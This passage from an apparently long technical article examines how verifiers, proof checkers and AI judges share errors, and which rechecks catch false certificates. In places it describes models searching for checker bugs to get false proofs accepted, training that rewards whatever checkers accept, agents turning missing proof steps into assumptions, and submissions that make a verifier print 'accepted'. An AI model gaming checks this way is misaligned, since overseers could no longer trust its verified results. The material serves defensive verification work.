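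*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three systems in which several computers cooperate, for example to keep copies of the same data. Through testing and code review, the researchers found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results to users. None was in the protocols that the developers had verified. Most arose where verified code met unverified code, because the proofs had made false assumptions about the network, the disk or the operating system. The researchers then built a testing tool focused on those boundaries that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

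## Failures that verifiers and their checkers share

A seventh kernel would have accepted Karazoupis's misstated Goldbach theorem, as the first six did, because it would have checked the same wrong statement. This is a common-mode failure, in which a single fault or shared assumption defeats both the verifier and its checker. Redundant hardware can fail the same way. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one kind of vibration affected all three parts of a system that its designers had tripled for safety.

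### What a small correlation does to two checks

Suppose a verifier and a checker each wrongly accept a false certificate with probability p. If their errors are independent, both accept it with probability p². If the errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for errors that always occur together, the probability is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

To see why, let X be 1 if the verifier is wrong and 0 otherwise, and let Y be the same for the checker. Each has mean p and variance p(1 − p), so their covariance is ρp(1 − p). The covariance also equals the probability that both are wrong minus p², and rearranging gives the formula.

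With p = 0.001, even a weak correlation matters:

| Correlation ρ | Both wrong, per million false certificates | Share of the verifier's errors that the checker catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99.9% |
| 0.01 | 11 | 98.9% |
| 0.1 | 101 | 89.9% |
| 0.5 | 500 | 50% |

At ρ = 0.1, both tools are wrong at the same time about 100 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. Making the tools more reliable doesn't remove the problem, because the formula is close to ρp when p is very small. The checker therefore misses about one in ten of the verifier's errors whether p is one in a thousand or one in a million.

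### Knight and Leveson's 27 programs

The best-known test of independence concerns N-version programming, in which several people or teams write the same program separately, and a voting system runs all the versions and uses the majority's answer. The Airbus A310 used a simpler form, in which two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system was disconnected if they disagreed. Predictions of very high reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently.

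Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, write the same Pascal program from one specification. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. The program had to decide from simulated radar points whether to launch a missile interceptor. It tested 15 conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius.

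Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each version, so that the screening would not remove the same faults from all of them. They then ran every version on the same million random inputs and compared its 241 outputs per input with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

Six of the versions never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. If the failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been about 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The excess was 100 standard deviations, too large to be chance.

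Version 8, from Virginia, failed on 323 inputs, and version 20, from Irvine, failed on 936. If their failures had been independent, both versions would have failed on the same input 0.3 times on average. Version 20 failed on all 323 inputs where version 8 failed, so it would have been useless as a check on version 8. The correlation between their failures was only 0.59 because version 20 also failed on 613 inputs that version 8 handled correctly.

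About half of the 45 faults involved more than one version. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. This is valid in exact arithmetic, but the program compared numbers with limited precision. The cosines of 0.001 and 0.002 radians, for example, both round to 1.00000. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is either zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson blame gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not the specification.

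Voting among three versions still reduced failures, from 70 inputs in 100,000 for a single version to about 4. But the rate would have been only about 0.1 in 100,000 if the versions had failed independently at the same individual rates.

### The dispute that followed

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students repeatedly criticized the experiment. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, nearly five years after first presenting their results.

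The critics pointed to a later UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages. Its developers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that identical faults were the wrong thing to count, because voting fails when programs fail on the same input, whether or not they contain the same fault. The UCLA researchers had not published a test of whether theirs did. In Knight and Leveson's own versions, many of the failures on the same input came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the program.

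Critics also complained that the students programmed casually and that 200 tests were too few. Knight and Leveson answered that the students had also tested their own work, and that the 200 tests were only an entry requirement for the experiment. The students' versions failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. Stricter development might reduce coincident failures, as the critics claimed, but they had no controlled experiment to support this.

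Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a vote produces a wrong result only if the versions make the same error. If they give different wrong answers, there is no majority. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no answer has also failed. Joseph's distinction does not apply to proof checkers, which only accept or reject, so two checkers that are wrong about the same false proof always agree.

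A NASA-led group then tested 20 programs from four universities and also found that failures were not independent. Knight and John Kelly, one of the critics, both co-wrote the study, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991).

Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the program they tested, whose versions had between 327 and 1,004 lines. They did not claim that N-version programming never works. Their experiment therefore can't be used to set ρ for two modern proof checkers, but it makes ρ = 0 a poor default assumption.

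ρ is especially hard to measure for very reliable systems. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption at the failure rates that life-critical software needs. Critical systems on US commercial aircraft must not fail more than about once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to be 95% confident that a system meets this limit.

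### Shared errors in AI-written programs

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI. They gave the original specification to 23 language models, running in five coding tools, and asked each model to write the program in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those made no errors on a million inputs.

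Two or more versions failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if they failed independently. Changing the language made little difference. Of the 146 pairs of versions in different languages where both failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

The most common mistake was in testing whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three points, which may be much larger than necessary. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. A program with this mistake therefore wrongly reports that they don't fit inside a circle of radius 6.

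Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. No group failed on more than 419 inputs, while one version failed on 10,469. Voting could not correct the circle mistake in groups where two members had made it.

### Shared errors among AI judges

Asking several language models to review a formal statement raises the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often AI judges make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two responses. Their main test used five small open models with two prompts each, for a total of ten judges. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21. They convert this into an effective number of independent judges:

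n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.21) ≈ 3.5

This number measures how much the judges' average error rate varies by chance, so it doesn't mean three or four judges could replace the ten.

Stronger models shared more of their errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies and were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The formula for two tools gives a similar figure, 7.4, if each is wrong 8% of the time.

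A reviewer that makes different errors from the others is less useful if it makes many more of them. Adding five weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while the three leading models from different companies reached 93.3% on their own.

Using another type of AI judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared two types, language models and decision models. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort.

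A reviewer and an author can also make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that AI judges marked wrong answers as correct when they would have given the same wrong answer. This inflated the scores of models weaker than the judge, especially those from the same company. None of these studies tested reviews of formal statements, so their numbers may not apply there. But a model that misreads a textbook definition may well approve a translation based on the same misreading.

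### Shared errors among proof checkers

Lean Kernel Arena gives a rough measure of how much proof checkers' errors overlap. In late November 2026, nine of its 36 checkers accepted at least one of the 97 invalid proofs. These nine made 29 wrong acceptances in total, on only 14 different proofs, and six of them accepted the same proof. If each checker's errors had fallen on random proofs, the 29 errors would have covered about 25 proofs.

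This suggests that some proofs are hard for many checkers, just as some inputs were hard for many of the students' programs. But the Arena's tests are not a random sample, and the checkers are not all separate projects. The six that accepted the same proof include two pairs whose names suggest that each pair is two variants of one program. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for SAT or SMT solvers.

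### Where the dependence comes from

Two tools can share a fault for several reasons, each with a different remedy.

- Ported code. Lean4lean inherited the Collatz bug in this way, as de Moura reported. Translating a program into another language preserves mistakes in its logic. The remedy is to write the second checker from a description of the rules.
- A shared file format. All the Arena's checkers read proofs in the same export format, which includes facts that a checker could work out for itself. One is a flag that permits a shortcut in reasoning about a type. If someone sets it wrongly, every checker that relies on it can make the same mistake. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"* describes a checker that works out this property itself instead of trusting the file.
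- A shared library or compiler. Any program that called the compiled string function behind the false Fermat proof from Trail of Bits would have repeated its error. The remedy is to run the second check with a different compiler and libraries.
- Shared equations. Suppose a machine obeys dx/dt = x + u, and a controller sets u = −2x. The verifier then gets dx/dt = −x and proves that x shrinks to zero. A simulator that uses the same equations will confirm this on every run. But if the real motor delivers only 40% of the commanded force, the machine obeys dx/dt = x − 0.8x = 0.2x, and x grows. Only measurements of the real machine can expose the error.
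- A shared statement, as in Karazoupis's Goldbach theorem. The remedy is specification review.

Removing one link can leave another, since con-ron avoids con-leche's compiler but still follows its checking algorithm.

### Why a search can defeat independent checkers

The Collatz disproof combined unrelated bugs in two separately written kernels, so it does not belong in that list. It would still have passed both kernels even if their errors on ordinary proofs had been completely uncorrelated.

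An error rate describes a particular source of certificates. For honest proofs, p and ρ can be tiny, because honest authors rarely produce the strange expressions that trigger a kernel bug. Those rates don't apply to proofs from someone who searches for such expressions.

A second checker also adds much less protection when someone can search for flaws in one checker at a time. Suppose each of two kernels independently accepts one in a million malformed expressions. Someone who submits random expressions to both, and learns only whether both accepted, needs about a trillion attempts on average. Someone who can test the kernels separately can use about a million attempts to find a place that the first kernel fails to check, then another million to find something to put there that the second kernel accepts. That is about two million attempts in total, and a third kernel would add only another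 million.

This shortcut works only if the weaknesses can be combined in one proof. The Collatz proof could combine them because nanoda's bug fitted inside the argument that Lean's kernel ignored. A new checker therefore adds the most protection if it checks the parts of a proof that the others skip. Keeping the checkers' verdicts secret would not help much, since the kernels are public and anyone can run them separately.

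Training that rewards whatever the checkers accept can produce the same kind of search, even if nobody intends to deceive.

### The $256 wager

Max and Thomas, the two specialists who bet on future Lean exploits in September 2026, disagree about whether people would catch the result of such a search. To win, Max needs a flawed AI-generated proof to pass Comparator within a year and then survive 48 hours of scrutiny by at least two experienced Lean programmers.

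Max argues that companies have a strong commercial incentive to train models on theorem proving, because a computer can score the answers, and that such training regularly produces models that cheat. He suspects that models may already have cheated in Lean, since it is unclear whether OpenAI's reports of kernel bugs all came from deliberate searches. His work in computer security has also made him doubt that anyone can list every possible attack. Rowhammer, for example, corrupts data by exploiting the physics of memory chips, and a proof about software assumes that those chips work correctly.

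Thomas agrees that more bugs will appear and that some models will cheat. He bets against Max because he thinks an exploit is unlikely to survive close inspection. An exploit usually needs unusual commands, which reviewers can often find with a text search. It also has to look normal under every test that Lean programmers can devise, and he expects most exploits to be too fragile for that. He believes the Lean community collectively understands almost all the places where an exploit could hide.

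Thomas also listed a verified kernel among the developments that could let him win uncontested, and Lean began shipping with two the following month. This makes Max less likely to win through a kernel bug. A wrong statement now looks more promising for him, because extra kernels cannot detect it, and Thomas concedes that his analysis barely covers wrong statements.

Reviewers also have far more to read. The 13 million lines of Anthropic's Fermat proof took only 11 days to generate, according to Hales.

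The 48-hour condition makes the bet harder for Max to win than it may seem. A famous result would attract many reviewers, so a flaw in it might not last two days, while an obscure result might never get the two experienced readers the bet requires. If nobody finds the flaw before the year ends, Max can't show that he was right.

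## What each check costs and what it misses

Every re-check has blind spots. Extra kernels, for example, cannot detect a wrong statement. The table compares the six checks against the six ways a false certificate can pass. It assumes that people do each check well. In particular, it assumes that the proof checker is itself verified, calculates exactly and reads the original problem, and that the replay, the second tool and the proof checker all run on a clean computer that never executes the submission's own code.

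| Check | Rounding in the verifier | Bug in the verifier | Unproved assumption | Interference | Wrong model | Wrong statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact replay | caught | sometimes | missed | sometimes | missed | missed |
| Second tool | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | missed | missed |
| Proof checker | caught | caught | sometimes | caught | missed | missed |
| Axiom audit | missed | sometimes | caught | missed | missed | missed |
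| Running and searching | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes | sometimes |
| Specification review | missed | missed | missed | missed | sometimes | sometimes |

Exact replay repeats only the calculations that the verifier recorded, so it misses any case that a bug made the verifier skip. A second tool can find the missing case unless it makes the same mistake, and tools share mistakes more often than they would if their errors were independent.

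Proof checkers differ in how they treat gaps in a proof. Lean's kernels accept any declared axiom, while Philipp's format for Z3's proofs marks each step that the solver cannot justify as a hole, and a hole always fails the check. A second kernel accepts the same axioms as the first, but a second verifier that starts again from the claim does not need them.

An axiom audit can flag a bug indirectly, as when it listed a compiled calculation among the axioms of the false Fermat proof from Trail of Bits. It misses assumptions that an author has written into the theorem itself, since "if A, then B" can have a complete proof even if nobody has proved A. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE*, Lu, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe using AI agents to translate a hundred-page proof from quantum complexity theory into Lean. In late April only one `sorry` remained,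 but 114 of the 283 planned results were still unfinished, some because agents had turned missing steps into assumptions. Restoring the intended statements raised the `sorry` count to ten. The table classes a theorem with such an added assumption as a wrong statement.

Running and searching can expose any kind of fault, but only if the claim or one of the certificate's conditions is false and someone finds a bad input. Testers have to judge each run by what users want to catch a wrong statement, and run the real system to catch a wrong model. No check reliably catches either fault, because nobody can put a machine or a user's intention into a file for a program to compare.

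Philipp planted 61 defects in a system of verified checkers. None of the 44 that targeted the proof checker or the program that validates the translation into solver queries got through. The other 17 targeted ordinary programs that guard the process, for example by protecting specifications from edits or detecting empty tests, and 14 of them got through. Repairs aimed at those 14 then stopped them all, but this does not show that the repairs would stop new defects. A checker that secretly rejects certain valid proofs still satisfies its soundness theorem, so no program could catch that fault and only specification review could.

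### What the checks cost

Computing time is the easiest cost to compare. These figures come from the cases above, except for the one on Verus.

| Re-check | Time relative to the original verification |
|---|---|
| Marabou's proofs, C++ checker | under 1% |
| ric3's hardware certificates | 34% |
| Mathlib, nanoda compared with the official kernel | 47% |
| C program witnesses at SV-COMP | about 90% |
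| Verus's solver queries, Philipp's checkers | 96% |
| Marabou's proofs, Imandra checker | about 460% to 480% |

The Verus figure is for 20 Rust packages combined. For the three largest, it ranged from 58% to more than 700%, so an average is a poor predictor for the next project. Searching has no set end point, so the user has to decide when to stop.

The size of proof files can be a bigger obstacle than time. The export of the Riemann proof took up 61.6 GB, and the solvers in one pseudo-Boolean competition wrote more than 5 TB. Sending each step straight to the checker avoids storing the proof, but then nobody can recheck it later without solving the problem again. Runs and reviews need hardly any storage.

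Only proof checking requires changes deep inside the verifier. *Issues, Challenges and Opportunities in the Qualification of Formal Method Tools*, an abstract for a 2015 talk, called a fully certifying model checker unrealistic because of the programming effort and the size of the certificates. The hardware competition that Froleyks and colleagues describe has since shown that one is feasible, at least for circuits. The programming effort may also be falling. Philipp's AI agents added proofs to clingo, a solver for logic programs, in seven stages, and at each stage the modified solver's answers had to match the original's.

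Specification review uses the most expert time. In Lu and colleagues' project, people and programs produced 21,651 review comments and reports, and 55% concerned the mathematics or its agreement with the paper. Agents wrote all the Lean code, but an author of the original proof still audited the final theorem, and the team read its definitions down to Lean's basic terms.

Most checks also reject some valid certificates. Murray's first rounding-aware certifier cut the share of certified CIFAR-10 images from 46% to 19%, and ValidSDP almost never works on problems without a margin. The audit in *ProsaBuddy* (2026), a system in which language models write Rocq proofs, accepts only a limited range of commands inside a proof, so it can reject a valid proof that uses others. Wrongful rejections create extra work but don't let unsound certificates through. However, a team that sees too many of them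 will be tempted to loosen the check.

### Six faults in one controller certificate

Suppose a motor must keep a machine on a track near a target at x = 0, with x in metres. Without the motor, the machine drifts away from the target at a speed equal to its distance from it. The motor can add a velocity u of up to 1 metre per second in either direction, so dx/dt = x + u. A learner outputs the controller u = −2x, capped at the motor's limits, with the claim that a machine starting within 0.9 metres of the target stays within 0.9 metres.

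The certificate is the interval from −0.9 to 0.9. The verifier has to write a formal proof that the machine never moves outward at either end. At x = 0.9 the motor pushes at −1, so dx/dt = −0.1 and the machine moves inward. The left end is symmetric, so the certificate is valid. Each version below adds one fault.

1. Rounding. The interval extends to 1.00000001 on each side. At the right end the machine moves outward at 10⁻⁸ metres per second, but a verifier that uses 32-bit arithmetic rounds the position to 1 and gets 0. The drift feeds on itself, and after about 18 seconds the machine is a metre outside the interval.
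2. Bug. The controller never pushes right at more than 0.5, so at −0.9 the machine moves outward at 0.4. The verifier checks the right end twice and the left end never.
3. Unproved assumption. The controller is fine, but the proof uses `sorry` for the strength of its push at the ends.
4. Interference. The interval extends to 1.00001 on each side, and code in the submission makes the verifier print "accepted".
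5. Wrong model. The equation assumes that the controller reads the position continuously. The real one reads it every 1.5 seconds and holds its output in between. If it reads 0.5, it pushes at −1, and the machine passes −0.9 about 1.3 seconds later.
6. Wrong statement. The theorem says that the machine is within 0.9 metres at some time, instead of at all times. Since the start counts, this is true of every controller, and the learner proposes one that leaves the motor off.

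Each version goes through the six checks. The runs are 1,000 simulations that start from random points and use the verifier's equation. Their results are judged against what the user wanted. The second tool uses 64-bit arithmetic and does not share the verifier's bug.

| Fault | Simulated runs | Exact replay | Second tool | Proof checker | Axiom audit | Specification review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
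| Rounding | passes | stopped | stopped | stopped | passes | passes |
| Bug | stopped | passes | stopped | stopped | passes | passes |
| Unproved assumption | passes | passes | passes | passes | stopped | passes |
| Interference | passes | stopped | stopped | stopped | passes | passes |
| Wrong model | passes | passes | passes | passes | passes | depends on the reviewer |
| Wrong statement | stopped | passes | passes | passes | passes | stopped |

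The runs easily catch the version with the bug, because the machine escapes from 22% of its starting points. In the rounding version, only one start in 100 million fails. With interference, one in 100,000 fails, and 1,000 runs have a 99% chance of missing it. Testing the two ends of the interval would catch both of these faults, but with six variables the edge of the region is a surface with infinitely many points, so they can't all be tested one by one.

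The claim in the version with the `sorry` is true, so no run can refute it. The second tool proves that claim from scratch, so a user could rely on the tool's verdict but still not on the certificate.

The wrong model can pass all six checks. A reviewer who asks how often the controller reads the position will find the fault, and so will anyone who runs the real control program with its real timing. If those runs replace the simulated ones, then running the program, a proof checker, an axiom audit and a specification review together stop all six versions. The second tool could replace the proof checker here, which is useful if the verifier writes no proof.

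### Which check to run first

For two checks on the same certificate, the best order depends on what each costs and how often it succeeds. Suppose one check costs a and stops a share p of the faulty certificates, the other costs b and stops a share q, and their successes are independent. The average cost for a faulty certificate is a + (1 − p)b in one order and b + (1 − q)a in the other. Starting with the check that costs a is cheaper when

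a/p < b/q

For example, a one-minute search that catches 30% of faulty certificates should run before a one-hour proof check that catches 95%. Checking a faulty certificate then takes 43 minutes on average, compared with 60 in the reverse order. A valid certificate has to pass both checks, so it takes 61 minutes in either order.

Specification review is slow, but it should still come first. A team pays for it once per claim and for the other checks once per candidate, and if the statement is wrong, all the later work is wasted. This suggests the following order:

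1. Write the statement and the model, have other people review them, and freeze them.
2. Try to refute each candidate with edge cases, random runs and a gradient search.
3. List the axioms.
4. Replay the arithmetic exactly, or give the proof to a small checker. If there is no proof, use a second tool.
5. Run the deployed system, beginning where a failure would do no damage.

Several recent projects follow the first step. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of open problems in which two reviewers other than the author must approve each Lean statement before anyone writes a proof. The catalogue also records a hash of each statement, which exposes any later change. *Beyond the Library* (2026) presents a prover that accepts a proof only if the statement is unchanged byte for byte.

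A frozen statement can still be wrong, and trying to prove it is a good way to find out. Lu and colleagues had to correct two side conditions in a published theorem after their proof attempts got stuck. *Paper2Lean* (2026) therefore allows statements frozen before the proving stage to change if the proving agent finds a gap. A changed statement needs a new review. In *Formalizing inverse problems in the age of AI* (2026), each review record expires automatically when the statement or a definition it relies on changes, but not when only the proof changes.

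The second step needs new inputs for each candidate, because a learner can adapt to a fixed set. Fountoulakis and colleagues examined the five fastest programs from a contest in factoring matrices on graphics processors, where some entrants had used AI coding agents. All five had passed every accuracy test in the contest, but each failed at least one of 1,050 further cases from the contest's generator, and the winner failed 155. Four of them contained special code for matrices that the generator produces.

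Listing axioms is quick enough to do for every candidate. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports doing so for every compiled proof from three language models on four benchmarks.

### What assurance standards require

*Requirements on the Use of Coq in the Context of Common Criteria* (2021), from France's cybersecurity agency ANSSI, combines several of these checks. Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying secure products. Evaluators must recheck all the compiled files, including libraries, with coqchk, a smaller separate checker. They must also list the assumptions behind each key theorem.

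ANSSI adds two requirements that an axiom audit does not cover. Developers must give an example that satisfies all their hypotheses at once, because anything can be proved from contradictory hypotheses. They must also show that each type they define has at least one member, or justify in depth why they have not. The type of whole numbers n with n = n + 1 has no members, so every statement about all such numbers is true. In the machine example, a theorem about every controller that pushes at −2 would be equally uninformative, because the motor's limit is 1 and no such controller exists. Both requirements take little effort and belong with the specification review.

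Railway engineers often rely on a second tool to check the first. Under the European standard EN 50128, a class T2 tool can fail to reveal a defect but cannot put one into the software, while a class T3 tool produces output that can end up in the software. The developers of ProB, a class T2 model checker, want it to reach T3. *Checking Computations of Formal Method Tools* (2014) presents a separately written program that rechecks ProB's solutions and can be simpler than ProB because it doesn't have to find them. *Making ProB compatible with SWI-Prolog* (2022) describes running ProB on two implementations of Prolog and accepting the output as safe only if both agree. This protects against faults in a Prolog implementation, but a mistake in ProB's own code would affect both runs.

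According to *The CLEARSY Safety Platform* (2020), railway standards assume that two tools from independent teams with different technologies cannot show exactly the same faulty behaviour. Knight and Leveson's experiment and its repetition by Ron and colleagues in three languages make that hard to accept as a general rule.

In aviation, a verifier whose results nobody rechecks needs formal qualification under the DO-330 standard. *ESBMC* (2026) lists what this involves, including documented requirements, a verification plan and strict version control. Each release that changes the verifier's capabilities may need qualifying again, which is a heavy burden for a program under active development. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) investigates whether developers could qualify a small proof checker instead of the model checker. If regulators accept this,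 developers can update the model checker without having to qualify it each time.

### Deceptive and very large certificates

Opening a possibly deceptive certificate to try a few quick checks can be a mistake. Lean's manual warns that merely building a hostile library can compromise the computer, which would make any further check meaningless. It recommends going straight to Comparator, with the option that runs several kernels. The statement is still written first, on a trusted machine. Random runs also come later in the order, because they are unlikely to activate a hidden trigger. They are still worth doing in a sandbox, since they can expose a wrong model, which the proof checker cannot do.

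A very large certificate can be impractical to recheck after every edit. *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős-Mollin-Walsh Conjecture below 10^14* (2026) describes a Lean proof that rests on 3,524 separately checked calculations. The conjecture is that no three consecutive whole numbers are all "powerful", where a number is powerful if every prime that divides it does so at least twice. Rechecking all the calculations after every edit would exceed the project's free computing allowance, so each edit instead triggers an axiom audit of the supporting theorems and a check of the calculations' stored records. A separate Python program also computed the values that the calculations had to match.

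This arrangement is reasonable if someone repeats the full check before others rely on the result and whenever a change affects the calculations. The recheck may also fail to finish. Under ANSSI's rules, if coqchk doesn't finish, evaluators must report it and developers may use only the plugins in Coq's standard library, because coqchk can no longer expose a faulty plugin.
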